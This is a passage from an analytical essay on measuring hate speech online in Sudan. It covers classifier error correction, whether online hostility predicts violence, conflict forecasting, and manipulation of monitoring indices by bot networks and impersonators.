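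A new classifier changes the trend even if the posts stay the same. In the test results that Cheboi and colleagues published for Sudan, the peacebuilders' old keyword list flagged about 5.8 per cent of 4,645 posts, and the new classifier flagged about 7.0 per cent of the same posts. A team that switched from one to the other between two months would report a rise of about a fifth from the switch alone.

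Build Up's tools were changing as the series began. Sutjahjo (2025) filed a second round of Sudanese labels on 11 September, in *Experiments/hate speech sudan annotations round 2*. Build Up's *Smart Social Media Analysis (Part 1)* (2025), a webinar held on 15 October, introduced classification by language models as Phoenix's newest feature. The second version of the Sudanese classifier came out in January 2026. Build Up doesn't say which classifier produced which month's figures. Its assurance since March that it has used the same methods refers to data collection, so the labelling may have changed.

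The biggest change in the series came in April, and it's the hardest to interpret. Build Up describes it as a 79.39 per cent decline in posts containing hate speech, and elsewhere as a drop in their share. If the share fell by that much, it was about 30 per cent in March, six times the figure for October, the month of the El Fasher massacres. If the count fell by that much, and March's share was closer to May's 11.75 per cent, the total number of posts collected must have shrunk by about 60 per cent in a month. Yet the number of peace posts rose slightly, to 1,860. A new classifier or an arithmetic error would also explain the reported decline.

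Build Up credited the fall in hate speech to coordinated peace messaging and the anniversaries of Sudan's 2019 revolution. It advised peacebuilders that investing in civilian peace groups was now more likely to produce measurable shifts. In May the share of hate speech nearly doubled. A donor who had followed the advice because of the earlier fall alone would have relied on a figure that nobody outside Build Up can reconstruct.

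Counterspeech can push the index up too. Suppose a classifier flags 7 per cent of posts in a normal month. After a massacre, a tenth of all posts are counterspeech, and the classifier wrongly flags one in five of these. The index rises to 8.3 per cent, even though the added harmless posts have lowered the real share of hate speech. A flood of news reports and condolences, which the classifier seldom flags, would lower the index. On 27 October, when videos of executions in El Fasher spread, posts on X reached about 15 times the daily average, so both effects probably occurred.

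### Likes and comments

Some teams weight posts by engagement, on the reasonable view that a post nobody sees does little harm, but a handful of posts can then decide the result. Insecurity Insight's *Tracking Aid Narratives on Social Media* (2026) found that ten Facebook posts from one local aid organisation drew about 37 per cent of all the comments captured in the report's Sudan monitoring over two weeks in January.

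A topic's share of engagement can also rise because total engagement falls. Build Up's *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report May 2026* (2026) reports 702,000 likes on peace posts, 0.23 per cent of all likes. Its *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report June 2026* (2026) reports 1.28 million, or 1.03 per cent. Likes on peace posts rose by 82 per cent, but their share more than quadrupled because total likes fell from roughly 305 million to 124 million, a fall Build Up doesn't comment on. Over the same month, peace posts' share of all comments rose from 0.35 to 12.77 per cent. Build Up sensibly warns against reading this as support, since many of the comments were attacks. Peace posts barely changed as a share of all posts, so a jump that size in one month also calls for a check on how the comments were counted.

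### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A flagged share mixes real hate speech with false alarms. A team that knows its classifier's error rates can separate the two, much as epidemiologists correct for an imperfect medical test. In the symbols of the precision formula (*p* for prevalence, *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate), the flagged share is *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p*, the true share, gives

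true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The Sudanese classifier's published recall of 38.8 per cent and precision of 42.5 per cent imply a false-positive rate of about 4.35 per cent. For October, the formula gives an estimated true share of (4.91 − 4.35) / (38.8 − 4.35), or about 1.6 per cent, which would make about seven in eight flags false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate by about a third of a point, to 4.0 per cent, would raise the estimated true share by more than half, to 2.6 per cent.

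These results illustrate the method and are not estimates of hate speech in October, because Build Up doesn't say that the October figures came from that version of the classifier, and the figures in the published test table are slightly inconsistent. The classifier's overall accuracy (92.0 per cent) implies a false-positive rate of 3.6 per cent, which would put the true share at 3.7 per cent. The table's average of the recall for hateful posts and the recall for harmless ones implies a false-positive rate of 6.8 per cent, which is higher than the whole flagged share, so the formula returns a negative number. The error rates of the old keyword list also give a negative number.

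A negative result means that false alarms alone could account for every flag, not that there was no hate speech. Cheboi and colleagues' labellers marked about 8 per cent of their random Sudanese sample as hateful, five times the corrected October figure. October may have been unusual, or the posts may have been collected differently, but the most likely explanation is that these error rates don't apply to the October data.

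Even if the table were perfectly consistent, the true figure could be anything from zero to about 3.5 per cent, not exactly 1.6, because the test set was only a sample. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so labelling more harmless posts for the test set would narrow the range, while collecting ten times as many posts would hardly change it.

False alarms also hide the size of changes. With these error rates, the index would be 4.35 per cent in a month with no hate speech at all, and each extra percentage point of real hate speech would raise it by only about a third of a point. Build Up's share rose from 6.21 per cent in April to 11.75 in May, an increase of 89 per cent. The formula gives estimated true shares of 5.4 and 21.5 per cent, a fourfold increase. The May estimate is hard to believe when the labellers found 8 per cent, which is another reason to doubt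 that one set of error rates fits the whole series. The direction of a change is more reliable than its size, provided the error rates are the same in both months.

A classifier's recall may change over time. If people adopt new code words and recall falls from 39 to 30 per cent while the true share of hate speech stays at 8 per cent, the flagged share falls from 7.1 to 6.4 per cent. The dashboard then shows a 10 per cent improvement, and the formula also gives a false decline if it still uses last year's recall.

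### Keeping the months comparable

The easiest safeguard is a fixed panel of accounts and keywords. The team calculates an index for this panel alongside the one for the whole collection. When a page on the panel closes, the team recalculates the earlier months without it. Doing this for February would have shown how much of the 22.8 per cent fall came from the closed RSF pages. A panel goes out of date as people move to new accounts and use new words, so the team has to update it once or twice a year. Each time, it should run the old and new panels together for a month to measure the difference between their indices.

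A new version of the classifier can also shift the trend line. Before switching, the team can run the new version over posts from several past months and redraw the line. Joining the old version's results to the new version's at the switch leaves a jump in the chart that someone may later mistake for the effect of a battle.

The monthly hand-labelled random sample, which helps catch new code words, can also set the level of the index. With 1,500 posts, a true share of 8 per cent can be estimated to within about 1.4 points either way. If three people each read every post at 100 an hour, the work takes 45 hours in total. A rise from 8 to 9 per cent would be too small to detect, but a rise to 11 would show. Reading 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged posts instead narrows the margin only to about 1.3 points, because a classifier that misses six in ten hateful posts leaves most of them in the unflagged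 group. For a classifier as weak as the Sudanese one, the monthly level should therefore come from the hand-labelled sample. The classifier is more useful for choosing which days and places to examine. Over a few months, the labelled posts would also show whether its recall is falling.

The chart itself should show error bands that include the uncertainty in the error rates. With 78,000 posts in October, the flagged share of 4.91 per cent had a margin of only about 0.15 points, but the corrected share had a margin of nearly two points.

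For each platform, the team should report the number of flagged posts, the total number of posts and the flagged share together, with the classifier version and any change to the lists. Build Up described May's change as an 89.22 per cent increase in posts containing hate speech, but that figure is the rise in their share, from 6.21 to 11.75 per cent. The number of such posts may have risen by more or by less. May's full entry would read about 9,800 flagged posts out of 84,000, or 11.75 per cent, and the same three numbers for April would show how much the number of flagged posts changed.

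## Whether online hostility rises before violence

The RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, on 26 and 27 October 2025, after besieging it for 18 months. The surge on X that Build Up recorded that month, to about 15 times the daily average, came on the 27th. The peak coincided with the killings, so it could not have served as a warning. Observers had warned for months of what would happen if the city fell, but they could see the siege without reading any posts.

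Build Up lists four other surges that month, and each followed a news event. The International Criminal Court convicted the militia leader Ali Kushayb on 6 October. On the 9th, France 24 reported on the army's alleged use of chlorine gas. The army's commander met Egypt's president on the 15th, and indirect peace talks began in Washington on the 23rd. The last surge before the city fell was about those talks.

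These counts include all posts, even condolences and appeals for help, so threats against the people of El Fasher could have risen in the weeks before without changing the total much. Checking this would require a daily count of hateful posts about the city, but Build Up's report gives only a monthly figure for hate speech.

The posts that followed the massacre may still matter for the next one. Pro-army accounts called for arming civilians in northern, eastern and central Sudan, and Egyptian accounts urged young Sudanese in Egypt to go home and fight. In a long war nearly every post follows one attack and precedes another, so it's hard to tell a reaction from a warning.

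### Warning, reaction or common cause

Hostile speech and violence can rise together for several reasons. The speech may come first, as when a militia leader calls on followers to attack a neighbouring town. It may be a reaction to violence that has already happened. Or something else, such as an election or an army massing outside a city, may produce both.

Increases in online hostility after violence are well documented. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (2018) covers 19 months of posts on Twitter and Reddit and compares the hate speech after each attack with an estimate of what people would have posted without the attack. Extremist attacks tended to lead to more messages that directly advocated violence. *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (2026) notes that the hashtag #StopIslam trended on Twitter after the Brussels attacks of 2016.

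A similar pattern appears in Mexico. Amarasinghe, Nanlohy and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping violence perceptions through YouTube comments*, scored 14.8 million comments for words connected with violence. Days with exceptional scores coincided with events such as the 2020 protests over a death in police custody and the 2023 unrest after the arrest of Ovidio Guzmán López. The researchers tested whether recorded violence predicts the comments, not the reverse. The scores tracked ACLED's death counts in populous areas and official homicide figures in sparsely populated ones, where news coverage is thin. The method therefore looks promising for finding violence that the press has missed, rather than for forecasting it.

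Common causes are hard to detect in real data because nobody controls them. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) avoids this problem with a simulation in which AI agents play members of rival groups and the researchers control how threatened the groups are. Hateful language rose with the threat. Earlier hostile acts, hateful language and prejudice had no clear effect on it once the analysis accounted for threat. A simulated society may only reproduce patterns from its language model's training text, so the result illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about Sudan or Kenya.

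Online hostility can help forecast violence even when something else causes both. If residents see soldiers gathering and post angry messages a week before an assault, the posts are a useful warning even though they didn't cause it, provided there was no quicker way to learn about the soldiers. Deleting posts to prevent attacks is harder to justify, because it works only if the posts help cause the attacks.

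### Comparisons that can tell them apart

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Posts before and after an outbreak of violence | Whether speech changed around that time | Whether the change gave any warning |
| Actual posts and an estimate of what people would have posted without the attack | How much the attack changed speech | Whether speech also rises before attacks |
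| Forecasts of attacks with and without data on posts | Whether posts carry advance information | Whether speech causes attacks |
| Places that received the speech and similar places that did not | Whether speech increases violence | When the next attack will come |

Miner and Ortega (2024), in *An NLP Case Study on Predicting the Before and After*, compared Twitter and Reddit before and after the start of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They found a noticeable difference and concluded that social media can help identify future conflicts before they arise. The data don't support that conclusion because they contain no case in which the discussion changed and no war followed. The study's reported error of nearly 1.2 per cent is for predicting toxicity and other features of the language, not the outbreak of a war. The Thomson Foundation found that hate campaigns preceded many military operations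 in Sudan, but judging whether such campaigns predict operations would also require a count of the campaigns that no operation followed.

Comparing the two periods also requires a classifier that works equally well in both. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, a study of Ukrainian posts around the 2022 invasion, uses classifiers trained on a hand-labelled set with 1,000 posts from before the invasion and 1,000 from after. A classifier trained only on wartime posts might miss peacetime hostility and so exaggerate the increase.

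To compare forecasts with and without posts, researchers often use a Granger test, which takes its name from the economist Clive Granger. The analyst forecasts this week's attacks from earlier attacks, then adds earlier hostile posts to see whether the forecast improves. In its simplest form the second forecast is

attacks this week = *a* + *b* × attacks last week + *c* × hostile posts last week

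If *c* is indistinguishable from zero, there is no evidence that posts help predict attacks in this simple way. The analyst then swaps the two series to see whether attacks predict posts. Each can predict the other, and posts can predict attacks without causing them if a common cause affects speech sooner than violence.

*Triggered* (2026) describes earlier work in which the test showed that coded hostile terms, or dogwhistles, spread in a more radical online community before a less radical one, and not the other way round. To measure how outside events affect extremist groups, *Triggered* estimates what would have happened without the event, because that gives both the size of the effect and its uncertainty.

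### Why recent violence is the baseline

Violence tends to recur in the same places, and people post angrily after it. These two facts alone can make a useless hostility index look like a good predictor. In an invented example, a team follows 20 districts for 50 weeks, which gives 1,000 district-weeks.

| This week | District-weeks | Attack the following week | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, high online hostility | 90 | 54 | 60 per cent |
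| Attack, low online hostility | 10 | 6 | 60 per cent |
| No attack, high online hostility | 30 | 2 | 7 per cent |
| No attack, low online hostility | 870 | 38 | 4 per cent |

An attack followed 56 of the 120 weeks with high hostility (47 per cent) and 44 of the 880 other weeks (5 per cent). But the posts added almost nothing for anyone who already knew whether there had been an attack that week. After a week with an attack, the risk of another was the same whatever the level of hostility. After a week without one, the risk was 7 per cent if hostility was high and 4 per cent otherwise, a difference that rests on two attacks.

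Warnings would also be most useful in quiet weeks, but studying those weeks takes a lot of data. To distinguish 7 per cent from 4 per cent with reasonable reliability, the team would need about 600 quiet weeks with high hostility instead of 30.

### Tweets near 10,071 attacks

The most ambitious positive result comes from researchers in Ecuador and at the US Naval Postgraduate School. *Predicting organized collective violence through hostile discourse in social media* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2025) describes a multilingual language model that learned to detect what people write before collective violence. It predicted more accurately than older machine-learning methods. It also captured emotional dimensions of the posts that helped it distinguish those written before violence from those written after.

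The method is easiest to follow in a related master's thesis by Mendieta (2022), *Predicting Collective Violence from Coordinated Hostile Information Campaigns in Social Media*. Mendieta took deadly incidents between August 2013 and July 2014 from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish record of organised violence, and kept the 10,071 with an exact day and place. Mendieta then took a Twitter archive for the same year, which held a random tenth of all traffic, about 12 billion tweets, and kept 23.3 million tweets from within 70 kilometres and seven days of an incident.

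Each tweet then got six yes-or-no labels, three for whether an incident followed within seven days and 10, 30 or 50 kilometres, and three for whether one had come before. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random tweet from inside a category above a random tweet from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. The three language models scored between 0.72 and 0.73, and the best of the older methods, a random forest, scored 0.60. Part of that gap may come from the amount of training data, since the older methods learned from 1.5 million tweets and the language models from nearly 17 million.

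A score of 0.73 is a real signal, but it's a long way from a warning system, for reasons that mostly go back to how Mendieta built the collection:

- Every tweet came from somewhere near a killing. Even the ones that served as "non-violence" examples lay within 70 kilometres and a week of one. The model never saw a peaceful region, so its score doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm there.
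- Most tweets carry no GPS position, so Mendieta placed them by the home town in the user's profile. Somebody who had fled Aleppo for Berlin could still count as posting from Aleppo.
- The Middle East had 8,083 of the incidents, or about 22 a day. With that many, the week before one incident is often the week after another, and the same tweet gets both labels.
- Spanish was the most common language in the collection, although only 100 of the incidents took place in the Americas. A few killings near large cities probably supplied a great many tweets, and a model can score well on those partly by recognising where people are from.
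- Mendieta doesn't describe separating the training and test tweets by date or place. If tweets near the same incident landed in both sets, the test was easier than forecasting a new one.

The headline score also averages the "before" and "after" labels, which are not equally reliable. Mendieta and Warren's *Model Card for m2im/smaller_labse_finetuned_twitter*, which documents one version of the model, reports that it is most reliable on posts written after violence and close to it. It is weaker on posts written before violence, and at 50 kilometres it often confuses the two. Mendieta and Warren advise using it on batches of posts rather than single tweets, and they warn that it has limited use in long-running wars such as the one in Ukraine. The same limit applies to the war in Sudan.

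Mendieta also found that the number of tweets was about the same before and after an incident, unlike in El Fasher. This probably means most people tweeting near a killing were writing about something else.

Neither the thesis nor the model card compares the language model with a forecast based on recent attacks. An earlier model from the same laboratory came closer to such a comparison. It divided the world into about 20 million squares, each five kilometres wide, and predicted violence in each square every week from population, roads, night-time lights, past conflict and the number of tweets. Mendieta reports that its accuracy fell substantially without the tweet counts. This is the best evidence here that online activity improves a forecast that already includes past conflict. But the model ignored what the tweets said, so the result supports monitoring for unusual activity more than for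 hatred. Mendieta recommended adding the language model's output to this forecaster as a next step, which would be the right test.

### Thirty influential Kenyans

Mahony, Albrecht and Sensoy (2019), in *The relationship between influential actors' language and violence*, studied the language of a few powerful people instead of the public's. With help from experts on Kenya, they chose 30 influential figures and collected 6,100 of the figures' tweets from 2012 to 2017. Commercial software scored the tweets as positive, negative or violent by counting words from lists.

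Mahony and colleagues then gave a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, the scores for the previous 30 days along with ACLED's records of riots, attacks and other events. They trained it on data from 2012 to 2015 to predict whether average deaths from political violence over a set number of days ahead would be at least 25 per cent above the overall average. They tested it properly, on later data from 2016 and 2017.

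The program's accuracy approached 85 per cent when it predicted the level of violence 100 to 125 days ahead. It did badly at five or ten days, when it almost always predicted low violence. At very long ranges it almost always predicted high violence. Mahony and colleagues suggest that leaders' words take time to have an effect.

I can think of no way to read the 85 per cent as strongly as it sounds.

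The test covers 730 days, or only about six separate periods of 125 days. Predictions made on neighbouring days cover almost the same future, so they succeed or fail together, and six outcomes are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

Elections are an obvious common cause, since politicians speak differently before them and Kenyan elections have often brought violence. Kenya voted in March 2013, during the training years, and in August and October 2017, during the test years. Election dates alone might have predicted violence nearly as well as the tweets did. The inputs also included ACLED's records, and Mahony and colleagues left measuring each input's contribution to later work, so their result can't show how much the language added. They claim only an association, not a cause.

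The data were also thin, as the 30 people each tweeted once every 11 days on average. The list left out many local figures who might mobilise a crowd, and the software could not detect dogwhistles or monitor the small meetings that matter so much in Kenyan politics. Following particular speakers is still an attractive idea, since a speaker's status is part of the UN's test for incitement, but this study is a pilot.

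### Violence that needs a crowd

Some kinds of violence need public talk beforehand. Organisers of a demonstration have to tell people where and when to come. Mahony and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Kallus, who collected material from more than 300,000 web sources in seven languages and searched it for mentions of future dates. A rise in mentions of a date could predict a mass protest on that day. Twitter users were calling for a protest against Hezbollah in Beirut four days before it took place, and signs of the mass protests that preceded Egypt's coup of 3 July 2013 appeared as early as 6 June.

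The language used around a protest may help predict whether it will turn violent. Gersema's *Social media posts may signal whether a protest will become violent* describes University of Southern California research that linked moral rhetoric on Twitter to violence at protests. People were also more willing to endorse violence when they believed that others in their network shared their moral view of the issue.

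The link is looser for attacks by individuals. *Conspiracy to Commit* (2025) found that online demand for some conspiracy theories improved a model's predictions of hate crimes, but the relationship varied by topic and had no clear causal direction. Earlier research on hate speech and hate crime ran into the same difficulty.

Online warning is more plausible for riots, mob attacks and communal reprisals than for air strikes or the storming of a besieged city, because an army planning an assault has good reason to keep quiet. A monitoring team should test its index separately on each kind of violence, since an average could hide that the index is useful for riots but not for battles.

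### What radio in Rwanda does and doesn't show

Propaganda can cause violence, and the best-known evidence comes from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM encouraged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with better and worse reception, which varied because hills blocked the signal in some places. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence. The broadcasts increased militia violence in neighbouring villages as well as in those that could hear them.

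The political scientist Scott Straus (2007) attributed less of the violence to the station. He studied the reach, timing and content of the broadcasts, interviewed perpetrators, and argued that the broadcasts were not a primary cause of the genocide and mattered only in a setting that was already violent. The two findings are compatible, because the broadcasts could have caused a tenth of the crimes, an enormous number, without being a primary cause of the genocide.

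Neither result would have helped anyone predict when the killing would start. RTLM had been on the air since July 1993, and the genocide began in April 1994, within hours of an attack that killed the president. An alarm that responded to hostile broadcasts could have sounded for months before then. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison between places shows that the same broadcasts did more harm where more people could hear them. That is a good argument for stopping such a station, and it would help a forecaster identify the most exposed districts.

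A similar study examined social media in a country at peace. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees in Germany, mostly in towns where more people used Facebook. The link weakened during internet and Facebook outages. Because the outages interrupted the posts without changing the news, it is harder to attribute the whole pattern to a common cause such as news events.

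### Forecasts that don't use posts

A team should compare its index with existing forecasts to see whether the index is worth having. VIEWS, a forecasting system from researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, relies heavily on the record of past conflict. In its first competition, entrants predicted changes in the number of battle deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes the next competition, in which entrants had to forecast the number of deaths in each country and month, with a measure of uncertainty.

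The teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before those months had happened. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), one of the entries, sorts each country's situation into a few predefined conflict states. It estimates the chance of moving from one state to another, then predicts deaths given the state. A model like this needs no online posts or hate speech classifier. But because it works with whole countries and months, it can't identify which village is in danger, so local information could still help.

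Conflict history is least useful for prediction where there has been no recent conflict. A country at war this month will very probably be at war next month, but a new outbreak in a peaceful country is rare and has no recent attacks leading up to it. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the hard problem in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022). They reduced more than four million newspaper articles to a set of topics and used changes in the mix of topics to predict outbreaks, which helped in these cases. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) also forecasts conflict from newswire text, but for the groups that are fighting.

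News has some advantages over posts for predicting violence. Archives go back decades, so a model can learn from many outbreaks, while a social media collection may cover only one or two. News archives also don't lose material when platforms delete posts. And coverage of topics such as the economy or the courts can change before anybody writes anything hateful. Posts are faster and more useful in places that reporters seldom visit, as the Mexican comments suggest, though people there also post less.

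The fairest trial of an online index would follow the VIEWS format on a smaller scale. Before each week begins, the team would record two forecasts for each district, one based on recent attacks and news and one that also uses online posts, and neither could be changed afterwards. After a year, the team would compare their accuracy, with separate results for districts that had been quiet and for each kind of violence. If adding posts does not improve the forecasts for quiet districts, the index may still be useful for describing public anger, but it should not be used as a reason to evacuate a village.

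## Manipulation by parties that want a response

When a monitoring index leads to action, people have a reason to tamper with it. A losing army may want foreign troops to come, while the winning army wants them to stay away. The table lists who could plausibly gain from a stronger or weaker signal. Its entries are deductions from each party's interests, not findings.

| What an alert may bring | Who could gain from a louder signal | Who could gain from a quieter one |
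|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or an arms embargo | Opponents of the accused party | The accused party and its foreign suppliers |
| Peacekeepers or air strikes | The side that is losing ground | The side that is winning |
| Evacuation of aid workers | An armed group that wants no witnesses | Residents who depend on the aid |
| Removal of posts and accounts | Rivals of the people who wrote them | The people who wrote them |

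Evacuation is an easily overlooked response that a party may want to provoke. A besieger may gain more from a false threat that drives aid workers out of a town than from silence, so a party accused of atrocities won't always want monitoring to show calm.

### Whether the hope of rescue encourages provocation

Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) makes the best-known argument that the prospect of help can itself cause violence. The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Someone whose car is insured against theft may park it somewhere cheaper and less secure, or even arrange its theft if the policy pays more than the car is worth. Kuperman applies the idea to the Responsibility to Protect, which UN members endorsed in 2005 and which holds that other states should help protect people from genocide and similar crimes.

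Kuperman argues that most mass killing of a group by its own state is retaliation for an armed rebellion. In one count he cites, the victims' group had first challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. Few groups take that risk, and in a 1995 count only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were fighting a sizeable rebellion. The hope of foreign help makes rebellion more attractive because help would make winning more likely, but it often arrives too late or is too weak to stop the retaliation.

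Even an unlikely intervention can make rebellion worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rebel leaders value victory at 100 and count retaliation as a loss of 20. Fighting alone, they would win 5 per cent of the time, so their expected gain from rebelling is 5, less than the loss, and they don't rebel. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that foreign forces will intervene, and that with their help the rebels would win 80 per cent of the time. The chance of victory rises to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 27.5 per cent. The expected gain is now 27.5, which is more than the loss.

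The evidence comes mainly from Bosnia and Kosovo, where Kuperman interviewed most of the senior leaders of the groups that had sought independence. Kuperman's *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) includes unusually frank statements. Hashim Thaci, a founder of the Kosovo Liberation Army, acknowledged knowing that armed action would bring ruthless retaliation and endanger many civilians. Dugi Gorani, who negotiated for the Kosovo Albanians, said, "The more civilians were killed, the chances of international intervention became bigger". Gorani also recalled a foreign diplomat saying that foreign diplomats would not stay permanently in Kosovo until five thousand people had died, which in effect disclosed an alert threshold to a party that could help to reach it.

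Critics dispute several parts of the moral hazard argument. Jon Western rejects the reading of the historical counts, as Kuperman acknowledges. *Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes work by sceptics who see errors in blaming intervention for civil violence and offer other explanations. Bílková argues in *Some Caution, Please* (2012) that insurance and intervention differ too much in theory for researchers to apply the idea to intervention unchanged. Bellamy and Williams also question how far moral hazard applies to the Responsibility to Protect in *On the limits of moral hazard* (2012).

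Unlike an insured car owner, who takes the risk personally, rebel leaders have no contract, and much of the harm from their decision falls on civilians who may never have agreed to it. The choice of cases is also a weakness, because foreign forces intervened in both Bosnia and Kosovo, and leaders who won with foreign help may remember their plan as cleverer than it was. A fair test would also have to count governments that held back from killing because they feared intervention. Kuperman accepts that the prospect of intervention may have deterred some violence and that interventions have saved thousands of lives, so the net effect of that prospect remains uncertain.

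A monitoring team doesn't have to settle that argument, because the Kosovo statements show that some leaders have expected deaths on their own side to bring in outsiders and have gone ahead.

Governments can also use manipulation to prevent a response. Kuperman expects a state that fears intervention either to crush the rebellion before anyone can react, or to keep its violence below the level likely to provoke intervention and blame militias for any civilian deaths. A published threshold would help a government that chose to stay below it.

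Kuperman's main proposed reform, as described by the LBJ School at the University of Texas, is to avoid intervening in ways that help rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. This would weaken rebels' incentive to provoke the state, but both sides would then have a strong reason to distort evidence about whether it had targeted civilians.

### Rebels who address foreign audiences directly

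Rebels can't easily send ambassadors, because other governments don't recognise them as a state. Jones and Mattiacci (2017), in *A Manifesto, in 140 Characters or Fewer*, argue that Twitter gave Libya's rebels a substitute in 2011. It let them reach foreign voters and officials without going through journalists, and give talking points to politicians abroad who already favoured helping them.

Jones and Mattiacci found that the rebels' tweets increased US cooperation when they explained what kind of government the rebels wanted or emphasised the regime's atrocities. The researchers had also expected claims of battlefield success to help, but they don't report that effect. The study covers a single war, and the tweets' effect is hard to isolate because real atrocities would produce both more tweets about them and more American sympathy.

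Social media can hurry a decision even when every post is accurate, and nothing here shows that the rebels' reports were false. Mattiacci (2019) suggests that social media helped create the sense of urgency in which Barack Obama intervened in Libya and Donald Trump ordered strikes on Syria, both without consulting Congress.

Researchers and investigators still dispute what outsiders should have believed about Libya. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013), a policy brief based on Kuperman's research, argues that the uprising was violent from the start, that Muammar al-Qaddafi did not target civilians, and that NATO's action made the war last about six times longer. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that Qaddafi's forces had committed crimes against humanity. If investigators can't agree two years later, a classifier reading tweets in the first weeks has little chance of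 determining which account is right.

### Fake crowds

Crowds of fake accounts make a view look more popular than it is. People in the Gulf call these accounts "electronic flies", and the Sudanese call them "electronic chickens". *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* (2026), published by the UNESCO Chair on Data, Media and Society at the University of South Carolina, documents three networks on X that mostly promoted the RSF and the political line of the United Arab Emirates, which many accuse of arming the RSF.

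The biggest of the three appeared about a week after the RSF took El Fasher, where UN investigators later found the hallmarks of genocide in the RSF's actions. From about 4 to 20 November 2025, its accounts pushed a series of hashtags blaming the army for hunger and for refusing a ceasefire, along with one that read "Life Returns to El Fasher". Each hashtag rose for two or three days before the next replaced it. The analysis covers about 80,000 posts by 21,000 accounts and classes roughly 19,000 of those accounts as bots or tightly coordinated. X recorded more than 91 million views of the posts.

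The evidence of coordination is strong, though the exact number of bots is less certain. The scoring gave extra points to accounts opened in August and September 2025 because the researchers had already seen a jump in new accounts in those months, so creation dates can't independently confirm the score. Empty biographies and usernames full of digits also counted against an account, but real people have those too. The published method includes no test on accounts known to be genuine. However, several signs that had little to do with the score also suggested coordination. In a sample from all the hashtags, 96 per cent of the posts came through X's website, although people discussing politics mostly use their phones.

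Campaigns of this size could distort a monitoring index. Suppose all 80,000 campaign posts had entered a collection like Build Up's October one on Sudan, which had 78,000 posts and 3,826 flags. If the classifier flagged none of the campaign posts, the share of posts flagged as hate speech would fall from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 4 per cent of them, roughly its error rate in the published Sudanese test, the share would fall to 4.4 per cent, but the number of flags would almost double, to about 7,000. Teams could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same posts, depending on whether they track the share or the count.

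A smaller network of about 310 accounts was active for more than two years, and its operators put more work into it. They gave old accounts new names and profile pictures, turning "Sherly Codoy", for example, into "Latifa Al Saadi". About 40 of the accounts got X's verification badge after the company began selling it. A monitoring team that gives verified accounts extra weight would have given it to these accounts.

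*Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* focuses on the RSF's supporters, partly because more evidence about them was accessible, but acknowledges that the army spreads propaganda too. Darfur24, a Sudanese news site, summarised an assessment that found fake networks on both sides, with the army's supporters relying more on the volume of posts and on Sudanese abroad. Accusations of fakery also need checking because the other side benefits from them. The Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's "fake-female" online army boosts RSF messaging, security source says* (2026) reports more than 3,000 pro-RSF accounts posing as women, but the claim rests on one unnamed security source.

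*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that used AI to urge Iranians to revolt. The researchers, from Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and from Clemson University, judge that an Israeli government body or a contractor working closely with one most likely ran it. The accounts were created in 2023, but nearly all their activity began in January 2025, and Citizen Lab found that it was at least partly synchronised with Israel's military campaign that June.

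An outside monitor could take such a campaign's calls for an uprising as evidence that one is coming. Fifty accounts would hardly affect a count of millions of posts, but they could mislead an analyst who picks out striking examples.

### Warnings in somebody else's name

Impersonators can also spread fear or hatred while posing as members of the group they want to discredit. This can corrupt an index that sorts posts by the side the author seems to support, because the classifier would attribute the hate to that group.

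The chain messages that spread in Myanmar in September 2017 came close to this kind of manipulation. They circulated on Facebook Messenger ahead of the anniversary of the 11 September attacks, in the weeks after the army began driving the Rohingya out of Rakhine State. Buddhists received warnings that Muslims were about to attack, while Muslims received warnings that Buddhist nationalists were organising against them. Relying on sources he didn't name, Paul Mozur reported in the *New York Times* in October 2018 that military intelligence had spread both rumours through accounts posing as news sites and celebrity fan pages. Researchers who had followed the campaign told him that it was meant to make people feel that only the army could protect them.

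A system that collects public posts would have missed private messages like these. It could have detected only their effect, as frightened people on both sides began to post about an imminent attack. Those posts would all have come from real people, so a check for fake accounts would not have flagged them.

### Slanted reports of real and invented events

False reports sometimes reach the people who decide on a response. In October 2025 Algeria's representative to the UN cited a photograph of a public hanging as evidence of RSF abuses. According to Daily Sabah's *Social media fuels Sudan's civil war, humanitarian crisis*, the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that the picture had appeared months earlier in Chad and was unrelated to Sudan. The RSF did commit atrocities that month, but someone who checked only the picture could have concluded that the accusation was invented.

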